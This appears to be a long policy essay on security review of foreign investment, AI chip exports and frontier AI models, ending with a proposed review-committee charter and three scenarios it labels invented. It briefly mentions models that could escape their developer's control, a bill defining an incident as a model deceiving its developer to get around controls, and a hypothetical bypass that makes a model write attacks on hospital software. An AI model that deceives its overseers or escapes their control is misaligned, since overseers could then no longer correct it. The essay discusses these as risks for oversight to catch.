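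Dustin Tingley and colleagues found evidence that American politicians use security arguments for other purposes. For *The Political Economy of Inward FDI Flows*, they searched official statements and local newspapers for opposition to 569 attempts by Chinese companies to buy American ones between 1999 and 2014, and found it in about 60 cases. Opposition was more likely when the American industry had high unemployment or when China restricted American buyers in the same industry, even after the researchers accounted for how sensitive the target was. In 2005, for example, the Chinese appliance maker Haier gave up its bid for Maytag, which makes washing machines, to avoid a political fight.

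These were mostly objections by members of Congress, who risk little by speaking out, and they don't show that CFIUS gave in. Still, they are a reason for an interagency body to ask what is behind a security claim before acting on it.

### What studies of lobbying have found

Research on lobbying and CFIUS is thin, mainly because the committee keeps its cases secret. Presidents have also decided few cases, which leaves researchers little to compare.

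Li's *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions* uses 700 CFIUS cases, assembled from company reports, news stories and law firms' briefs, to estimate how likely American targets of Chinese buyers were to face a review. Li used patent agreements to measure how much leading Chinese companies depended on each target's technology. The estimated chance of a review rose from 51% for a target with no such agreements to 99% for the one with the most important technology. This pattern does not by itself show capture, because CFIUS would produce the same one if it were reviewing deals as it is supposed to.

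Companies that seemed least exposed to government regulation were 8% more likely to face a review than typical ones. Li interprets this as the government using CFIUS to gain influence over firms it can't easily control in other ways. The evidence for that is weaker, because the estimate uses only 81 observations and measures regulation by how often executives discussed political risk with investors. Government contractors were slightly less likely to face a review, which might reflect good connections, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis doesn't include lobbying, and it covers which deals CFIUS reviewed but not what it decided.

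Li's case study covers lobbying by Lattice Semiconductor, a chip company that spent more than $120,000 in 2017 to lobby over its sale to a Chinese-backed fund, after doing little lobbying in the previous three years. President Trump blocked the sale anyway. In 2018, Google, Intel and several other large technology companies lobbied against a bill to widen the committee's powers, but Congress passed it by a large margin. Bauerle Danzman (2025) argues that framing the bill as a security measure limited business opposition. These defeats suggest that lobbying has limits when the government sees a threat from China. Successful lobbying would be harder to find, because it might persuade officials not to object in the first place.

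Researchers know more about ordinary merger reviews, in which the government checks whether a deal would harm competition. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) found that companies got more favourable results when they came from the constituency of a powerful politician who oversaw the regulators. To test whether the politician was the cause, the paper examined cases in which such politicians left their posts for unrelated reasons, as well as equally powerful politicians who had no authority over the regulators. CFIUS may be less open to this pressure because any member can object, or more open because nobody outside can see the case.

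Practising lawyers disagree about how political CFIUS has become. O'Melveny thinks politics has increasingly influenced its decisions under both parties. Morgan Lewis's *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) found no significant correlation in the 2025 figures between President Trump's new investment policy and case outcomes. Both could be right, since a few political decisions on famous companies would hardly affect the overall figures for 347 filings.

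### When the government takes a share

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. BIS had restricted the H20 in April and still lists this among its achievements for the year. In December Trump set the government's share at 25% for the more powerful H200.

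The 15% deal had a weak legal basis, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) notes that the January rule coincided with a 25% tariff on chips like the H200. Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, and the rule requires exporters to ship it from the United States, so the government can collect the tariff when the chips enter the country. A tariff is easier to defend in court, but it affects the people deciding in much the same way.

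Suppose a chip sale would bring the United States $30 million in benefits, mostly company profit, and officials expect it to do $45 million in harm to security. They should refuse it. If the government also receives $25 million from the sale, an official who adds that to the benefits gets $55 million and approves it. But if the seller pays the $25 million out of its profit, the official has counted that money twice. The payment only moves money from the company to the government, so the country still gains $30 million.

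If the Chinese buyer pays a higher price, the extra money is a real gain for the United States. But the chips are just as dangerous, and the calculation assumes that money can make up for military harm.

Defenders of the charge say the public should share in a profit that exists only because the government grants a licence. Trump also called the H20 obsolete, which implies that selling it posed little risk and the payment was a bonus. A charge can also discourage marginal sales, as a pollution tax discourages pollution, although a flat 25% is the same for harmless and dangerous buyers.

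The defence works if the government would have approved the same sales without payment. Otherwise, it accepted a security risk in exchange for money. Outsiders cannot tell which happened with the H200, because Trump announced the approval and the payment together, before the departments had reviewed any buyer.

A 25% share brings the government $250 million for every $1 billion of sales, more than BIS's 2024 budget. BIS doesn't keep the money, so its staff have little to gain. Pressure to allow the sales is more likely to come from the White House and the Treasury, which would lose income if they later stopped them. The golden share in U.S. Steel creates a related problem, because the government holds special rights in a company whose foreign owner it also oversees.

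An AI body should finish its security review and record the result before anyone negotiates a payment. Funding reviewers from charges on approved sales would be worse than the present arrangement, because their salaries would depend on approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) proposed licence fees to pay for enforcement. A flat fee on every application, approved or not, would be much safer, though it would burden small exporters more.

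### A small industry with scarce experts

Chip exporters mostly want the government to approve more sales. Because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, an AI developer may also want the government to restrict a rival. A body that is harsh toward one company could therefore be captured by another, so auditors should look for uneven treatment as well as leniency.

The largest developers already have better access than the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the draft of the government's review framework, which smaller companies could not see. It makes sense to consult the companies that will submit most of the models, since they know how long a test takes and what would disrupt a launch. But nobody else could tell the government how the rules would affect them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that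 even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one.

It is unclear whether the framework favours the largest companies. Nolan notes that the exemption for open models could help developers trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models that seem to have government approval. Comparing the draft with the final text would show whether the changes mainly helped the companies that commented, but the White House has published neither.

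Government testers and company researchers also come from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano, who became the first head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. Someone with that background knows where a developer's tests are weak. But testers may hold shares in a former employer or hope for a job at a company whose model they are judging.

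Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. That isn't enough in such a concentrated industry, because officials who still own shares in one developer may profit when the government delays a competitor's model. Suppose ten people can run the government's hacking tests, and six of them came from three large developers, two from each. If testers step aside only from their former employer's cases, eight can work on each of those developers' models. If they also step aside from competitors' cases, only four can work on any of the three developers' models. Requiring testers to sell their shares before they start would keep eight available for each developer and remove most of the financial conflict.

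Rules about where testers can work after leaving government are harder to get right. A two-year ban on joining any developer would protect the tests but discourage many of the people the government most needs, since the companies pay far more. A paid wait of six months to a year would cost the government some money but lose fewer applicants. Testers should also stop working on a company's cases as soon as they begin discussing a job with it.

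### Safeguards and their costs

| Risk | Safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A tester favours a past or future employer | Recusal, sale of shares, and a paid wait before joining a developer | Fewer applicants, and fewer testers for some cases |
| Large developers shape the rules in private | Show every draft to all affected developers; keep a log of meetings | Slower drafting and less candid conversations |
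| One agency controls what comes to a vote | Let any two members put a case on the agenda | More meetings, some on weak cases |
| The testers' parent department puts pressure on them | A separate budget from Congress | No secretary to defend them in budget fights |
| A security agency refuses too easily | A written statement of the harm and of what refusal would cost | More work before an urgent decision |
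| The White House steers individual cases | Published criteria, written instructions and written dissents | Less flexibility, and a risk of leaks |

Published criteria make favouritism easier to see, because a rejected applicant can compare its case with the standard. But a developer can also use them to learn what to hide in a test. The body could publish the kinds of harm it considers, the evidence it wants and the order of its steps, while keeping exact test questions and thresholds secret. The chair would sometimes need to depart from the criteria to address an unforeseen danger, and should then have to explain why in writing.

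Written dissents would have helped outsiders judge both the H200 approvals and the missing Entity List additions. But officials who write for the record may become less willing to change their minds, and a leaked dissent can embarrass a government during a negotiation. Limiting dissents to one page and to contested cases would reduce these risks.

The rules can require a President who wants a particular result to put the instruction in writing, with a name and a date, before the members vote. This may block some instructions, because an official may refuse to sign an order that they would have passed on by telephone. But the rules cannot stop a determined President, who appoints the department heads and can replace most of them.

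## Outside review and measures of performance

Courts and Congress can check a President even when the committee's own rules can't. Judges can review whether the government followed the law in a particular case, and legislators can demand information or change the law. Neither is well placed to judge how dangerous a chip or a model is, so outsiders also need figures on how well the committee decides across many cases.

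### What a court can examine

Since 1988 the CFIUS statute has barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to suspend or prohibit a deal, or the findings behind it, so a judge can't overturn the decision by finding that the foreign buyer was harmless. Ralls, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, brought the main case testing how far this bar extends.

In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, some of them near Navy sites. It filed with CFIUS only after learning that a review was imminent, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the statutory bar on judicial review covered the President's decision but not a constitutional challenge to the process that led to it. Brower and Weigel explain that the court found the government had taken Ralls's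 property without due process. A company in this position must be shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it, but the government need not disclose classified evidence or the President's thinking.

Ralls gave up the wind farms under a settlement with the government that let it choose the buyer. Later applicants gained more from the case, because CFIUS now usually sends companies the unclassified evidence at least a few days before it acts. It does not send its analysis of why the deal falls within its jurisdiction, which makes its jurisdiction harder to challenge.

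The same right could help an AI developer more than an investor. Much of the evidence about an investor comes from intelligence, but a developer could try to reproduce a test of its own model if the agencies described the test in unclassified terms. But the right may depend on timing. *Ralls* concerned property the company already owned, and Brower and Weigel think it is unclear how much protection an investor has while waiting for clearance. By analogy, a developer ordered to withdraw a model would have a stronger claim than one waiting for permission to release it.

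Export controls are harder to challenge. Companies normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export-control work from that law. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. In *Dart v. United States*, the same appeals court accepted a claim that the commerce secretary had exceeded those powers, under an older export law with a similar exemption. But this kind of claim cannot overturn a decision that is foolish yet within the secretary's powers.

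Two 2024 Supreme Court decisions help companies somewhat. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable, which could matter for a phrase as vague as "emerging or foundational" technology. The Court also held that people facing certain government fines have a right to a jury. Brower and Weigel think companies could use that ruling to challenge CFIUS penalties, and an AI body that fined developers might face the same problem.

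Judges can also ask whether officials had a real security reason for a decision. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in California. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". She could reach that conclusion without deciding how far a commander should trust Claude in a war. But the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation, so a company can't count on this kind of review.

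### Lawsuits that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which had led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order and described the harm to its business as "existential". The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

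Lawyers disagreed about the merits. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also suggests that an exemption for widely distributed software might apply. That seems doubtful, since customers could use Fable 5 but not download it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

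Legion dropped the suit in July after users abroad regained access to the models, so no court decided the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The Nippon Steel litigation ended in much the same way. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel had argued that President Biden exceeded his powers and denied them due process by announcing his decision before CFIUS had reviewed the evidence. A ruling could have established whether later presidents may prejudge a case. But President Trump allowed the purchase, and the appeals court dismissed the suit at the companies' request on 30 June 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Steel v. Biden*. Nippon Steel also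 ended its litigation with the rival steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs and the president of the steelworkers' union (Nippon Steel, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nippon Steel Again Dodges Consumer Bid to Halt US Steel Purchase* (2026) reported that consumers who wanted to undo the purchase on competition grounds lost for good in March 2026.

Companies sue to get a deal or product back, and once they have it, they gain little by paying lawyers to establish a precedent. The government can therefore avoid a ruling by lifting the restriction, then use the same power again later. Federal courts normally drop a case when nothing remains to decide, so Congress can't simply order them to continue. Congress could instead require a court to rule on an emergency AI order within about two weeks, while the order is still in force. Classified evidence need not prevent this, because the CFIUS statute already lets judges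 read it in private.

### What Congress can learn and block

CFIUS sends Congress an annual report. After it has finished with a deal, it must also brief certain senior members who request it, in private if the material is classified. Like the signed certifications, these briefings come too late to affect the result. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further on export licensing and published the number of AI chips that BIS had approved for China.

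Agencies can ignore requests from Congress for a long time. In October 2025, four committee chairmen named sectors in which they wanted BIS to act, including chip-making equipment and undersea cables. S&P Global reports that at a budget hearing in July, Representative Bill Huizenga was still asking the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, why it had not. Congress has more leverage over an agency's budget. BIS wanted its enforcement funding raised from $122 million to $301 million, and Congress could make part of such an increase depend on publishing figures about disputed cases.

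Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review some chip sales and let it block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The bill sets two thresholds of chip performance. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern, including China. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting "present". The two opponents, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting, according to Roll Call.

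In July Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

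Scott gave the last approval the measures needed from congressional negotiators, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The negotiated version would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. As of 5 December, the measures are not law because both houses still have to pass the final defence bill and the President has to sign it.

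In January, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, endorsed a post on X saying that the bill would handicap President Trump's efforts to position the United States against China. This is a fair point about negotiations, since a promise to allow sales is worth less if Congress can cancel it. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted "present", told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and proposed moving the review to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production.

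Congress would rarely be able to cancel a sale the President wanted, though. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by its vote alone, so a joint resolution has to go to the President, who can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 2019 both houses voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

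The 30 days would therefore matter mostly because legislators could see a licence and question it in public before the chips were shipped. If Congress wanted a real veto, it could require its own approval for the few most dangerous sales. Those sales would then be blocked if Congress did nothing, and Issa's objection would apply more strongly.

### Five measures and how they mislead

Courts and legislators see one case at a time, usually a famous one. To judge whether the body generally works, they would need figures on all its cases, but each of the obvious figures can make an ineffective body appear to work well.

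| Measure | How a reassuring figure can mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Refiled cases start again at zero, and undecided ones don't count | Time since the first filing; age of undecided cases |
| Share of cases escalated | Agencies may find appeals too costly | A sample of disputes that nobody appealed, with the reasons |
| Dissents, and how often the body overrules them | Members may have stopped objecting | How approvals with and without a dissent turned out |
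| Reversals | Nobody may have looked at old decisions again | Whether new facts, a mistake or a new policy caused each one |
| Harm after approval | Nobody may have checked | Number of inspections, and how inspectors chose the cases |

Officials who expect Congress to judge them by their body's average time to decision have a reason to leave old cases undecided. Suppose a body decides 80 of its 100 cases in 30 days each and leaves the 20 hardest undecided. Its average is 30 days. The next year it decides 80 new cases just as quickly and also clears the 20 old ones, each of which has waited 365 days. The average rises to 97 days, although the body has done more work.

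Counts of dissents are of little use unless somebody checks how the cases turned out. Suppose the body approves 50 sales over the Defense Department's objection and 10 go wrong, while 20 of its 1,000 unanimous approvals go wrong. The sales Defense opposed failed ten times as often (20% against 2%), so the body should probably have given its objections more weight. If both groups had failed at 2%, the objections would not have helped the other agencies identify bad sales. Defense's counts of dissents and lost votes would be the same in both cases.

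A reversal may reflect politics more than the quality of the original analysis. When Trump ordered the second review of Nippon Steel's purchase, he became the first President to reopen a closed CFIUS review, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. A reversal should count against the body much more heavily when it happens because a tester found an error than when it follows an election.

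Harm after approval is what the public cares about most, but it is the hardest of the five to measure. If 100 approvals have led to no known harm, the true risk could still be 3% per approval, since 100 approvals at that risk would all turn out well about 5% of the time. The amount of harm found also depends on how hard the body looks for it. A body that doubles its inspections of exported chips will probably find more smuggling and look worse than one that never checks. Nobody can directly observe the harm that a refusal prevented, though investigators can sometimes learn whether the buyer got an equivalent chip elsewhere.

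### The pause in Entity List additions

Taken alone, the lack of new Entity List entries from October 2025 to July 2026 fits at least three explanations. Officials may have found few companies that deserved listing, the process may have broken down, or the White House may have held back listings to protect a trade truce with China.

Restraint seems the least likely explanation. In the same months, BIS was asking Congress for far more enforcement money, which would be odd if there were few suspicious buyers. The timing suggests that the truce with China was the reason. In November 2025, as part of a deal with Beijing, BIS suspended a rule that had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. But the truce alone would not explain why BIS listed no companies from other countries. Perhaps many of the candidates were front companies in China or Hong Kong that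 supplied Russia or Iran, or perhaps BIS stopped the whole listing process.

Commerce's reported delay in carrying out Trump's November decision on chip diversions suggests the holdup is near the top of the department. Yet BIS issued its rule on remote computing that month, so it could still tighten controls when the Treasury and the National Security Council pushed for it. Faisal's outlet reported in early December that senators had voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a 17 December hearing on Nvidia chips in China.

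The senators could ask for a record of every company that agencies had proposed for listing. If there were few proposals, that would suggest restraint, while many proposals that never came to a vote would suggest paralysis. If only the proposals involving China had stalled, the truce would be the best explanation. Written instructions to wait would settle the question, but they may not exist.

### A body that approves 98 of 100 cases

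Approval rates are a poor test of capture, as the Huawei figures showed, and no better as a test of competence. Suppose two bodies each receive 100 cases, 20 of them dangerous as proposed. Each refuses two of the dangerous ones and approves everything else, so both have a 98% approval rate.

The first body approves all 98 as the companies proposed them, including 18 dangerous ones. The second attaches conditions to those 18, such as requiring a developer to fix a safeguard before release or a data centre to drop a tenant. If the conditions work in 15 of the 18 cases, three dangerous approvals remain.

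A third body might also report 98 approvals out of 100 decisions but have received 120 applications. Companies withdrew the other 20 after officials warned them privately that they would lose. The body approved about 82% of the applications it received, and it may be the strictest of the three. CFIUS's results for 2025 were similar in that companies abandoned more deals over security terms than the President prohibited.

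An auditor would need each original application, the final terms and a record of every withdrawal to tell the bodies apart. Conditions should count only if they changed something that mattered and somebody later checked that the company had complied. Otherwise, a body could improve its figures by attaching a harmless reporting duty to every approval.

The auditor could then pick 30 of the 98 approvals at random and have outside experts review them again. On average they would find five or six dangerous cases at the first body and about one at the second. The experts should see the original file and the conditions but not the outcome, since people who know a sale went wrong tend to think the danger was obvious. The experts should also record any fact they needed but could not find in the file. If several files lack the same fact, such as who was renting a data centre's chips, the body needs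 better information more than a stricter voting rule.

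## A worked charter for a frontier AI review committee

This charter is one defensible way to combine the choices about members, votes, deadlines and evidence. The President could set up much of it by executive order, because the President can tell departments to consult each other before they use their existing powers. But section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 gives nobody a right to enforce that order in court. A committee created the same way could ask developers to wait for a decision but couldn't require them to.

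Congress is considering bills that would grant stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The charter needs similar powers but gives the decision to several departments under an outside chair, because Commerce also promotes the companies.

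The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, could adopt the parts of this charter that don't need Congress. The force approved its own charter on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the period ends on 12 February 2027. Under the charter proposed here, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the force, would write threat assessments and have no vote.

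### The charter

The word "statute" in brackets marks a provision that needs an act of Congress.

*Scope and legal authority*

1. The committee decides whether a developer may release a covered model, and on what conditions. It also decides applications for advanced chips or computing power that raise a new policy question. The chair decides other disputed applications under published criteria.
2. A model is covered if it could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or if it could escape its developer's control. The committee sets the thresholds by majority vote and the testers apply them, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.
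3. A developer submits a covered model at least 30 days before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and waits for the decision. (statute)
4. The chair can clear an update within five days if neither the model's dangerous abilities nor its safeguards have changed. Any one member can require a full review instead.
5. No department restricts a covered model under another law, such as export controls, except through this charter. (statute)

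*Members and chair*

6. Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security have one vote each. The fifth vote belongs to State in cases about chips and computing power, to Health and Human Services for models with dangerous biological abilities, and to the Treasury for all other models. The NSA's director does not cast Defense's vote.
7. The chair works for none of these departments, serves a four-year term after Senate confirmation, and votes only to break ties. (statute)
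8. The chair names a department to lead each case and negotiate with the applicant. A department in litigation with the applicant can't lead.

*Evidence file*

9. On day 1 the chair opens a file to two cleared readers from each voting department. It holds the developer's tests, the government's tests, the threat assessment, outside reports and members' objections. A department's time to respond doesn't start until its readers can open the file.
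10. CAISI tests every covered model, and the NSA adds its classified cyber test. Any member can ask once per case for a second tester.
11. Departments add evidence that weakens their own position within one business day of finding it.
12. Developers answer a fixed list of questions, and pay a penalty if they withhold test results. They see the government's unclassified results by day 10 and can reply until day 15. (statute)

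*Votes*

13. A majority of the votes cast can refuse a hosted model or attach conditions to it. Two objections stop the publication of a model's weights. A majority decides chip and computing cases.
14. Before refusing anything, members vote on any conditions that a member has proposed in writing.
15. If the committee restricts a model or a buyer after a full review, it reconsiders the restriction every 90 days. Lifting it takes four votes out of five.

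*Deadlines*

16. The committee follows the 30-day timetable. The clock pauses only while the applicant is answering questions. If a developer withdraws a model and submits it again, the days already used still count.

*Temporary orders*

17. A duty officer takes urgent reports at any hour. If testers confirm a serious and immediate danger, the chair can suspend a model for 72 hours. The order affects as few functions and users as will stop the danger, and developers of hosted models must be able to cut off groups of users separately. (statute)
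18. Three of the five members can extend the order to 14 days from the time it began. (statute)
19. The order then lapses automatically, unless all five members have taken part in a vote and a majority has chosen a longer restriction. That vote requires new evidence, or proof that the developer withheld results, and the signature of a deputy secretary from each department in the majority. If members haven't voted two days before the order expires, the deputies decide. (statute)

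*Appeal*

20. A department that loses a vote has one day to appeal, in one page. The deputy secretaries hear the appeal, then the secretaries, then the President. Deputies and secretaries need the same number of votes as the committee.
21. A developer can challenge a temporary order in a federal court, which rules while the order is still in force. (statute)

*Reasons and reporting*

22. The committee records its reasons, each member's vote and any one-page dissents. The chair publishes an unclassified version within 30 days.
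23. If the President or White House staff want a particular result, they put the instruction in the file, signed and dated, before the vote. Nobody negotiates a payment from the applicant until the committee has recorded its decision on security.
24. The chair reports to Congress every year on delays, dissents, reversals and known harm. Outside experts re-examine 30 approvals chosen at random.

Temporary orders need a statute because export controls may not authorize them and don't cover dangers that involve only Americans. In July 2026, members of the House proposed a separate power to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

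The test for using a temporary order is the hardest part to word. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" comes from Jacobs' description of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic has shown legislators a draft bill with a much higher bar, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays Politico's account. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

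A numerical threshold makes the power harder to abuse, but testers who have just confirmed a bypass can't work out by the next morning how many people it might kill. It seems reasonable to use the looser phrase for the first 14 days and require an estimate like Anthropic's for anything longer. A list of incidents would be a worse trigger. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as stolen weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That definition may suit a duty to report incidents, but it would not cover a dangerous bypass nobody had used yet.

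### The 30-day timetable

| Days | Step | If nobody acts by the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | CAISI, the NSA and any second tester test the model | The case goes ahead with the results available |
| 11–15 | Departments file their positions | A department that files nothing loses its vote in the committee |
| 16–18 | The committee votes | A hosted model is cleared; published weights and chip cases go to the deputies |
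| 19–21 | Deputy secretaries decide an appeal | The committee's decision stands; a case with no decision goes to the secretaries |
| 22–25 | Cabinet secretaries vote in writing | The last decision stands; a case with no decision goes to the President |
| 26–30 | The President decides | The last decision stands; if there is none, the applicant waits up to 14 more days while the chair decides |

If no department appeals by the end of day 19, the decision takes effect. In chip cases, officials use the first ten days to check the buyer and its customers.

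Ten days is short for testing, but it leaves time for a cabinet step if the secretaries vote in writing. If testers turn out to need more time, the committee should drop the cabinet step and send appeals straight from the deputies to the President. Testers can also keep working after day 10, and members get two business days to respond to an important late result.

Clearing a hosted model when the committee misses its vote protects developers from a slow government, but it makes the quality of the review depend on the testers' capacity. Suppose CAISI can test three models at once and five arrive in the same week. Two of them could reach day 18 with almost no results, and if the members are too busy to vote, the developers can release both. OpenAI has called for a strengthened CAISI to be the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's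 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The charter depends on something like that. Companies have also promised to hire outside auditors, whose reports could fill some gaps, but the companies choose those auditors.

### A flaw found two days after release

All the people, votes and dates in the three cases are invented. On Tuesday 2 March 2027 a developer releases a hosted model that the committee has cleared. On Thursday evening a university researcher tells the duty officer about a bypass that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. CAISI reproduces the bypass by noon on Friday. Mehta warns that a bypass that works on one company's system may work on similar ones elsewhere, so CAISI's testers also try the method on two competitors' models, and it fails on both.

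At 2 pm on Friday the chair suspends public access for 72 hours. Hospitals and security firms that the developer has already vetted keep their access. On Monday morning the committee votes four to one to extend the order to 2 pm on Friday 19 March. Commerce votes against the extension because the developer expects a fix within days.

The fix arrives on 15 March and blocks all but two of several hundred variations on the bypass. On 17 March, Defense and Homeland Security vote for a longer restriction, while Commerce, Energy and the Treasury vote against. The order lapses on 19 March, and the public can use the model again. The three departments that voted against have accepted a small remaining risk, and their reasons are on record in case they turn out to be wrong.

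The public loses access for 14 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for 18 days in June 2026, which is not much longer. The bigger differences are that the hospitals never lose access and the developer knows from the start when the order will end.

If the charter required four votes to lift a temporary order, as it does for a restriction that follows a full review, the three departments that want the model back online would be one vote short. The model would stay offline until Defense or Homeland Security changed its vote.

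### A three-to-two split over a model with strong cyber abilities

On Monday 5 April 2027 another developer submits a hosted model that finds software flaws better than any earlier one. The tests show it would help both defenders and attackers. By day 15 nobody disputes the results, but the departments want different things.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
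| Commerce | Full release | Staged release | Refusal |
| Treasury | Full release | Staged release | Refusal |
| Homeland Security | Staged release | Refusal | Full release |
| Energy | Staged release | Refusal | Full release |
| Defense | Refusal | Staged release | Full release |

On 20 April, day 16, the committee votes three to two against full release. Homeland Security has proposed in writing that utilities, hospitals, banks and security firms get the model 30 days before everyone else, so the members must vote on that condition before they can refuse the model. On 22 April they choose staged release over refusal by four votes to one. Defense could appeal the next day but expects the deputies to split the same way. The selected organisations get the model on 26 April and the public gets it on 26 May, unless a majority votes for a delay because of new evidence.

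Staged release won because a majority preferred it to each alternative, although only two departments ranked it first. Without the required vote on conditions, the three-to-two vote on 20 April would have ended in refusal. Commerce and the Treasury would have had to appeal to get an outcome that four of the five departments preferred to refusal. If a single department could veto a release, Defense could have blocked the staged release as well.

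The committee also has to choose who gets the model early. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural water utility could then qualify without a contact in Washington, and the developer would find it harder to fill the list with its best customers.

### A chip order with possible Chinese customers

An American company wants to sell 40,000 advanced AI chips to a data centre in Thailand. The Thai owner hasn't signed any tenants yet but is negotiating with a Singapore company whose ultimate parent may be in Shenzhen. If each chip has a total processing performance of 20,000, a Chinese-owned tenant would reach the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule by renting 600 chips, or 1.5% of the order.

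The chair opens a file on Friday 7 May 2027, after deciding that a data centre with unknown future tenants raises a new policy question. Intelligence reports leave it unclear who owns the Singapore company. Homeland Security has few chip specialists and files no position by day 15, so it loses its vote in the committee.

The committee votes on 24 May, day 18. Commerce and State support the whole order, while Defense and Energy oppose it. The chair breaks the tie against the sale because nobody knows who the tenant is. The committee then votes on Energy's proposal to deliver the chips in four batches of 10,000, with American inspectors counting each batch and checking the list of tenants before the next batch leaves. Commerce, State and Energy vote for the proposal, and Defense appeals. On 27 May the deputies uphold the plan by four votes to one, with Homeland Security's deputy in the majority.

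The count matters because a seller may not know where its chips have gone. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware chips were reaching China through Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. If the Thai owner moves the first batch to China, the United States loses control of 10,000 chips instead of 40,000. Inspectors could still miss a Chinese customer who rents the chips remotely through a front company, so the owner also has to keep records of who uses them.

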